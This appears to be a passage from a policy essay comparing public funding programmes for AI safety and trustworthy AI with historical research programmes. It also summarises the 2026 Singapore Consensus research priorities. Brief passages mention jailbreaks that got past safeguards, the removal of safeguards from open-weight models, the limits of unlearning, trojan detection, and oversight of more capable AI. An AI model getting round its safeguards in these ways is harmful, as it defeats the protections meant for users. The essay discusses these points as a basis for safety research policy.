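| Alignment Project | about $600,000 on average | mostly 6 to 24 months |
| NSF safety grants | about $1 million on average | up to 4 years |
| Rutgers-led reasoning grant | $7.5 million | 5 years |

The Rutgers-led group gets an average of $1.5 million a year, the same as the largest first-round AI Forge project, but five universities share it. An AI Forge team can therefore do more in its year. However, it cannot plan for the following year, because the published rules don't mention renewals. Universities can enter later rounds, which GovSignals expects about every six months.

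One-year projects let a funder change direction sooner when the technology changes, as it did during TrojAI. But the second list keeps interpretability, control and robustness, and several of its questions closely resemble earlier ones, which suggests that the underlying problems last much longer than the projects. A better plan would be to start many one-year projects and extend the best for three or four more years, which would still let the programme drop failures quickly.

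### What the security aims change

The security agencies' interest probably explains why this programme exists while the NSF's dedicated schemes for trustworthy AI are closed to new applicants. The work is officially fundamental research, and most of its research questions apply equally to a hospital or a power company. ARPA's early computing grants also had military sponsors, and their benefits were mostly civilian.

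The programme's aims limit who can take part. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can join, even as technical leads, but all foreign participants, including permanent residents, must file extra forms and get approval before the pitch. American computer science has long relied on students from abroad, so these rules probably exclude some of the best candidates to lead projects and discourage others from joining.

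They also affect the programme's research questions. Neither list has a question about fairness. The first list includes a question on systems that keep learning from new data while in use, which gives attackers a way to corrupt them gradually. DARPA "takes the position" that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and asks only how to secure them. That may be right for a drone facing an enemy who changes tactics every week. But whether a system that advises doctors should learn this way at all is still an open research question, and a civilian funder would have more reason to ask it.

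### Money and progress

The only published total for AI Forge is $40 million, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* reported in October 2026 from a Defense Department announcement. The announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, does not give the period the money covers or each agency's share. The $200 million promised in the same announcement for a network of "programmable cloud labs" is five times as much. Even if the NSF paid the whole $40 million in one year, it would be less than 0.5% of the agency's 2026 budget of $8.75 billion (ASME, *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*).

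If each project received the first-round limit of $1.5 million, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects, and fewer after computing and administration costs. DARPA said in June that it expected to make "several" awards a year.

The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. At that time the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The organisers promised to publish the next schedule on 23 October. The website still gave that date in late November, and they appear not to have published the schedule by early December.

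## How the cases compare, and how far the historical pattern fits AI

The table lists the historical cases first, then the programmes on trustworthy AI. The sums do not account for inflation. Where no total is available, the table gives a figure for part of the work.

| Case | Who paid | How much, how long | Who chose the work | How open | Route to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET and NSFNET | ARPA, then the NSF | about $10m in ARPANET's first four years; $57.9m for NSFNET over 7½ years | agency managers | open protocols and public technical notes | commercial carriers took over by 1995 |
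| US machine translation | Defense Department, CIA, NSF | $12m–13m, about a decade | the agencies | research papers | a slow Air Force service |
| ARPA's AI laboratories | ARPA | one MIT project: $2.3m a year, a third of it on AI; from 1962 | mostly the researchers | published methods | programming languages, trained people |
| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade ministry | about $400m, ten years | the ministry | free software at the end | very few |
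| Strategic Computing | DARPA | $1bn planned, ten years | managers | shared tests for speech | speech recognition products |
| CIFAR's neural network programme | Canadian governments and donors | a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars a year from 2004 | its members | published papers | companies hired the researchers |
| Verified software | Australia and France, then DARPA | about 25 person-years for seL4 and CompCert | laboratories, then DARPA managers | published methods | US agencies, some contractors |
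| XAI, GARD and TrojAI | DARPA and IARPA | XAI about $18m a year; four years or more each | managers | free tools and test models | other researchers |
| NSF fairness grants, safety grants and TRAILS | NSF with Amazon, Open Philanthropy and NIST | about $20m planned for each | researchers proposed, NSF picked | papers, some open code | mostly other researchers |
| TAILOR and ELSA | European Union | €19.4m together, four years each | member laboratories | papers, tests, a free handbook | few traces in standards |
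| Alignment Project | governments, companies and charities | £27m, mostly 6 to 24 months per project | researchers proposed, AISI picked | depends on the funder | too early |
| Safeguarded AI | Britain, through ARIA | £59m, 2024 to 2027 | programme director | free licences by default | too early |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the NSF | $40m reported, one year per project | companies and security agencies set the questions | shared, preferably open source | no awards yet |

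### What the successes share

Outsiders could use the results of every success in the table. Nobody owned the internet's protocols, Hinton's group published its methods, and DARPA built on Australian and French proofs. But openness alone was not enough, since the Japanese ministry also gave its software away and few people wanted it.

Funding and duration do not distinguish the successes from the failures either. The programmes in the last five rows of the table cost roughly $240 million in total, less than the Fifth Generation alone.

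The research that eventually paid off, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, usually had several funders in turn. American machine translation also had three sponsors, but all three took advice from the same committee, and most of the money stopped. Having many funders protects a field only if they decide independently. The Alignment Project has little of this protection, because although AISI lists 16 backers, its decision alone made a second round unlikely.

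Both of the big programmes of the 1980s committed most of their teams to hand-written rules. ARPA's similar bet on packet switching succeeded, so a funder can't rule out such bets, but it can limit what it spends on them, as ARPA did.

Fair tests also helped speech recognition and DARPA's helicopter programme. ALPAC's tests of machine translation were sound too, but they helped end American funding for a technology that later succeeded. A test of how well a method works today can't show what ten more years of research would achieve.

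Verified software passed its tests but found few buyers, and the same could happen to the results of most current programmes. AI Forge is the best protected against this, because the security agencies that helped choose its questions also buy software. This comparison rests on about a dozen cases, most of them famous, so it is only a guide to what can go wrong.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

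In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. They included academics, officials, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The resulting paper, the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, appeared in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Its four parts cover assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures. Preparing for failures is a separate part for the first time, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them.

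The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. The table matches some of them with public programmes.

| Priority | Programmes that cover it |
|---|---|
| Resistance to deliberate attacks | GARD, TrojAI, ELSA, AI Forge |
| Interpretability | XAI, AI Forge, ordinary NSF grants |
| Mathematical guarantees | HACMS, ELSA, Safeguarded AI |
| Control and oversight of very capable AI | Alignment Project, AI Forge |
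| Tests that predict behaviour in real use | AI Forge, AISI, CAISI |
| Groups of interacting AI agents | a heading on AI Forge's first list, but not its second |
| Effects on society, and recovery from failures | AISI's 20 projects on disruption, part of TRAILS |
| Safety of models with public weights | no dedicated programme |
| Safety practices inside AI companies | no dedicated programme |

Several funders support research on making AI systems resistant to attack, a problem that is far from solved. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. They are less sure about two other popular subjects. They think it is still unclear whether studying a model's internal workings gives better results than simpler methods, and they call mathematical guarantees impractical for today's most capable models. Both subjects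 are reasonable uses of public money, but funders should know that the research may not succeed.

The clearest gap is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can block dangerous requests to a model it runs on its own computers, but a user who has the weights can remove such a block. Researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but so far the best of these methods withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later.

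This research suits public funding well. Companies that sell closed models have little reason to pay for it, and university researchers can do much of it without anyone's permission.

Few programmes study what AI does to the people who use it. Companies have a reason not to pay for this research, since it might show that their products harm people. The Consensus proposes testing effects on mental health as doctors test a new drug, starting with small trials and gradually widening them. Cheaper methods can give early warnings. One study found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before journalists reported the problem.

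Low funding is not always a mistake, though. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of keeping child abuse material out of AI systems fairly mature and want companies to adopt existing methods, which more grants would do little to bring about.

The Consensus also covers only part of trustworthy AI. It leaves out single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars, so it would exclude most of the NSF's safety projects. It has no separate section on fairness or privacy, although both the NSF and the EU have funded research on them. It is best read as the agenda of people worried about general-purpose AI.

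### Private money is far larger

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a single share offering, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That is about 2,250 times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). In 1950, by contrast, the US government spent three times as much on research and development as the computer industry did.

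Money raised in a share offering is not reserved for research, and computer companies have never spent much of their money on basic research. In the early 1980s, basic research made up about one sixty-fourth of their research and development spending. The same fraction of $81 billion would still be $1.3 billion, or 35 times the Alignment Project's funding, so a company can devote a small share of its spending to fundamental research and still outspend a government programme on it.

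This greatly weakens the case for public money where companies want the results, but changes little where they don't, because a rich company has no more reason than a poor one to pay for research that mainly benefits others. It also makes public research more expensive, because companies bid up the pay of the few people who can do the work. Rising pay was Goolsbee's objection to sudden increases in research budgets. Governments can respond by training more people and recruiting from fields such as economics and pure mathematics, as AISI did.

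Governments can also get companies to contribute. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are giving $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's research consortium. Credits usually cost a company less than their list price, and scientists who learn to use its tools may become customers. Companies have no such incentive to fund studies of why those tools fail, so the gift doesn't show that they would support safety research on the same scale.

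### Researchers need access to leading models

ARPA owned its network, and DARPA's hackers had the source code of the vehicles they attacked. Companies own the leading AI models, however, and most outside researchers can only send questions to those models.

This is partly a technical problem. Bengio and colleagues describe secure facilities where researchers could examine a model without being able to copy it, and the company could not see which tests they ran. Engineers know in principle how to build such facilities, but companies have put much less of this knowledge into practice. It is still unclear how much access each kind of test needs.

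Government testers have better access to AI models than universities do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, often on versions that developers had supplied with the safeguards weakened or removed. The agreements are for government evaluators, so they do not directly help a professor with an NSF grant.

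The NSF plans up to ten regional computing hubs, but they can't run a model whose owner keeps the weights private. The NSF's money will go mainly to coordination, training and teaching, while the partners pool their resources to provide the computing.

Researchers can use open-weight models instead, but these lag behind the frontier. If a team starts a two-year project on a model 12 months behind and doesn't switch, it will finish with results about a model three years behind. That may not matter for a theorem, or for research on open-weight models themselves, but it mattered a great deal for TrojAI, whose usual detection methods did not carry over to large language models.

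The need for access changes what governments should provide, but it doesn't weaken the case for public funding. A grant to study the most capable models is of little use without access to them. Governments can negotiate that access, as CAISI and AISI already do for their own staff, or require it by law, which no charity can do. They could also pay for the secure facilities, for many research teams to share.

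### AI changes faster than earlier technologies

The internet took almost thirty years to go from a defence project to a commercial service, and reinforcement learning took nearly forty to produce AlphaGo. AI now changes a great deal within the term of a single research grant. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) stated that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents now handle much longer tasks.

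Faster change makes research go out of date sooner, which lowers its return. The benefit of $7.43 per dollar that Fieldhouse and Mertens found assumes that research loses about 16% of its value each year. If AI research loses 50% a year and everything else stays the same, their formula gives

1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.50) = $3.00.

That is still a good return, but nobody has measured the real rate of loss for safety research, and it could be higher or lower.

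The loss would also vary by type of work. A detector tuned to one generation of models can be useless within two years, while a theorem about when a weak checker can supervise a strong solver should last, as should a researcher's training. It therefore makes sense to spend less on fixes for particular models and more on theory, testing methods and training researchers.

Speed is also a reason to start early. In the same report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Funding research is one of the less risky ways to act before the evidence is in, because a failed project doesn't impose rules on anyone.

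Public agencies can sometimes act quickly. The US Energy Department invited proposals for the Genesis Mission in March 2026 and announced 278 awards in July. UW–Madison (2026) describes its five awards as nine-month projects worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. Quick decisions don't require every project to be short, so an agency could choose projects this quickly and still extend the best of them for years.

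### Reliable AI is also more capable AI

Proving a program correct did not make it more powerful, and often made it somewhat slower. By contrast, making an AI model more reliable, so that it follows instructions better or makes fewer mistakes, also makes it a better product that companies will use for more tasks.

Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and each mistake causes an accident. If people give it a million tasks a year, it causes 100 accidents. If a new method halves the rate to one in 20,000 and people then trust the agent with three million tasks a year, it causes 150. The number of accidents has risen, though the method may well be worth having because the extra tasks bring benefits too.

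Bengio and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", presenting research as safety work when it adds nothing to safety overall. Their example is research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which AISI funds. The same techniques could help a company build systems that people can no longer monitor. The research could still be useful, since someone will have to supervise such systems if companies build them anyway, but a funder can't tell from a project's title whether it will improve safety overall.

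Only this difference directly weakens the case for public funding. Companies have a reason to pay for research that improves their products, and the benefit of such research to safety is less certain. The NSF was sensible to exclude projects that would improve safety only by making a model more accurate.

Public money is best spent on research that makes AI safer without giving any company much of an advantage. Bengio and colleagues call some of these subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share. They include common filters for dangerous training data, shared reports of accidents, and chips that can prove what a company is running without revealing its secrets. Every company would benefit from these, but each has reason to let another company fund them.

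### Leaving it to companies and charities

The best argument for leaving safety research to companies is that they have the models, the computers and most of the experts. They can put a result into use within weeks, while ELSA's researchers had to hope that a standards committee would notice theirs. Companies also fund some research that doesn't fit their own plans, as OpenAI did through the Alignment Project.

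But OpenAI said it gave money because outsiders can do some kinds of research just as well. Those outsiders need funding, and OpenAI's gift was about a fifth of a fund that may not run again. Charities can fill part of the gap and take risks that officials avoid, but Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of technical alignment research, spent only about $12 million on it in 2024.

Bengio and colleagues add a more serious objection. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI accidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives did not get companies to use the methods. More research, from any source, would not have been enough to prevent those accidents.

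### Broad and lasting public funding

The Computing Research Association, which represents American computing researchers, wants the federal government to fund AI research broadly and for many years. Taufer and colleagues, writing for the association, argue that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, so the government should support many approaches, including alternatives to today's language models. They also want steady spending on equipment and support staff, because computers bought all at once will soon be "plentiful but obsolete". The histories of neural networks and reinforcement learning support their argument for broad, long-term funding.

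Their most interesting argument is that if a few companies control the resources, most research will go to those companies' problems, and nobody will know which ideas were lost. This is plausible, but almost impossible to test because the lost ideas can't be seen.

The weakness of broad funding is that most of it goes to other research. If the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for the NSF still holds, an extra $100 million for AI research would put only $10 million to $15 million into projects mainly about trustworthiness. The association's members would also receive much of the money, and an NSF grant supported the paper.

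American policy is moving the other way. The White House asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the NSF in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the Genesis Mission should add to the NSF's work, not replace it, because future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. In July the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

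### Targeted safety programmes

A targeted programme puts all its money into the problem, and in a small field modest sums can change a lot. DARPA also wants AI Forge to reduce the risk of these research problems enough that frontier companies are willing to invest in them. If that works, a small public programme could redirect a much larger sum of private money.

Officials running targeted programmes may choose the wrong problems, as they did with Strategic Computing, or lose interest. The NSF's dedicated schemes are now closed to new applicants, and ARIA has changed its aim halfway through. Broad funding helps protect against such mistakes, because a researcher whose subject has lost its programme can still apply for an ordinary grant. For trustworthy AI, targeted programmes are the better use of an extra dollar, but they would be a poor replacement for the NSF's general budget.

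### Making companies pay

Governments could instead make companies bear the cost of accidents. Liability does this directly, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Trout would therefore require a few frontier companies to each carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. A company could not use an insurer that it alone owned and that covered only itself. Trout hopes the companies would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together.

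A mutual insurer could solve the problem of shared benefits. If a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth at least $2 million to each of ten firms, none of them may be willing to develop it alone. By splitting the cost equally through their insurer, each firm would pay $1 million and gain at least $1 million on net.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost each company $200 million a year, more than five times the Alignment Project's total funding. Most of that would have to go into reserves for claims, but even a small part would pay for a lot of research by this field's standards.

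American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power stations, offers some precedent. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its premiums on what it finds. But insurers know far more about reactors than about AI, and Trout accepts that they will struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. They could still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers already do.

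If a company is liable only when it takes less care than is normal in its industry, a single insurer may profit from keeping normal standards low. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Insurance and liability would create the paying customers that verified software never had, and they would address the accidents that companies already know how to prevent. They would do less for research that is years from any product, because insurers can only require safeguards that already exist as a condition of cover.
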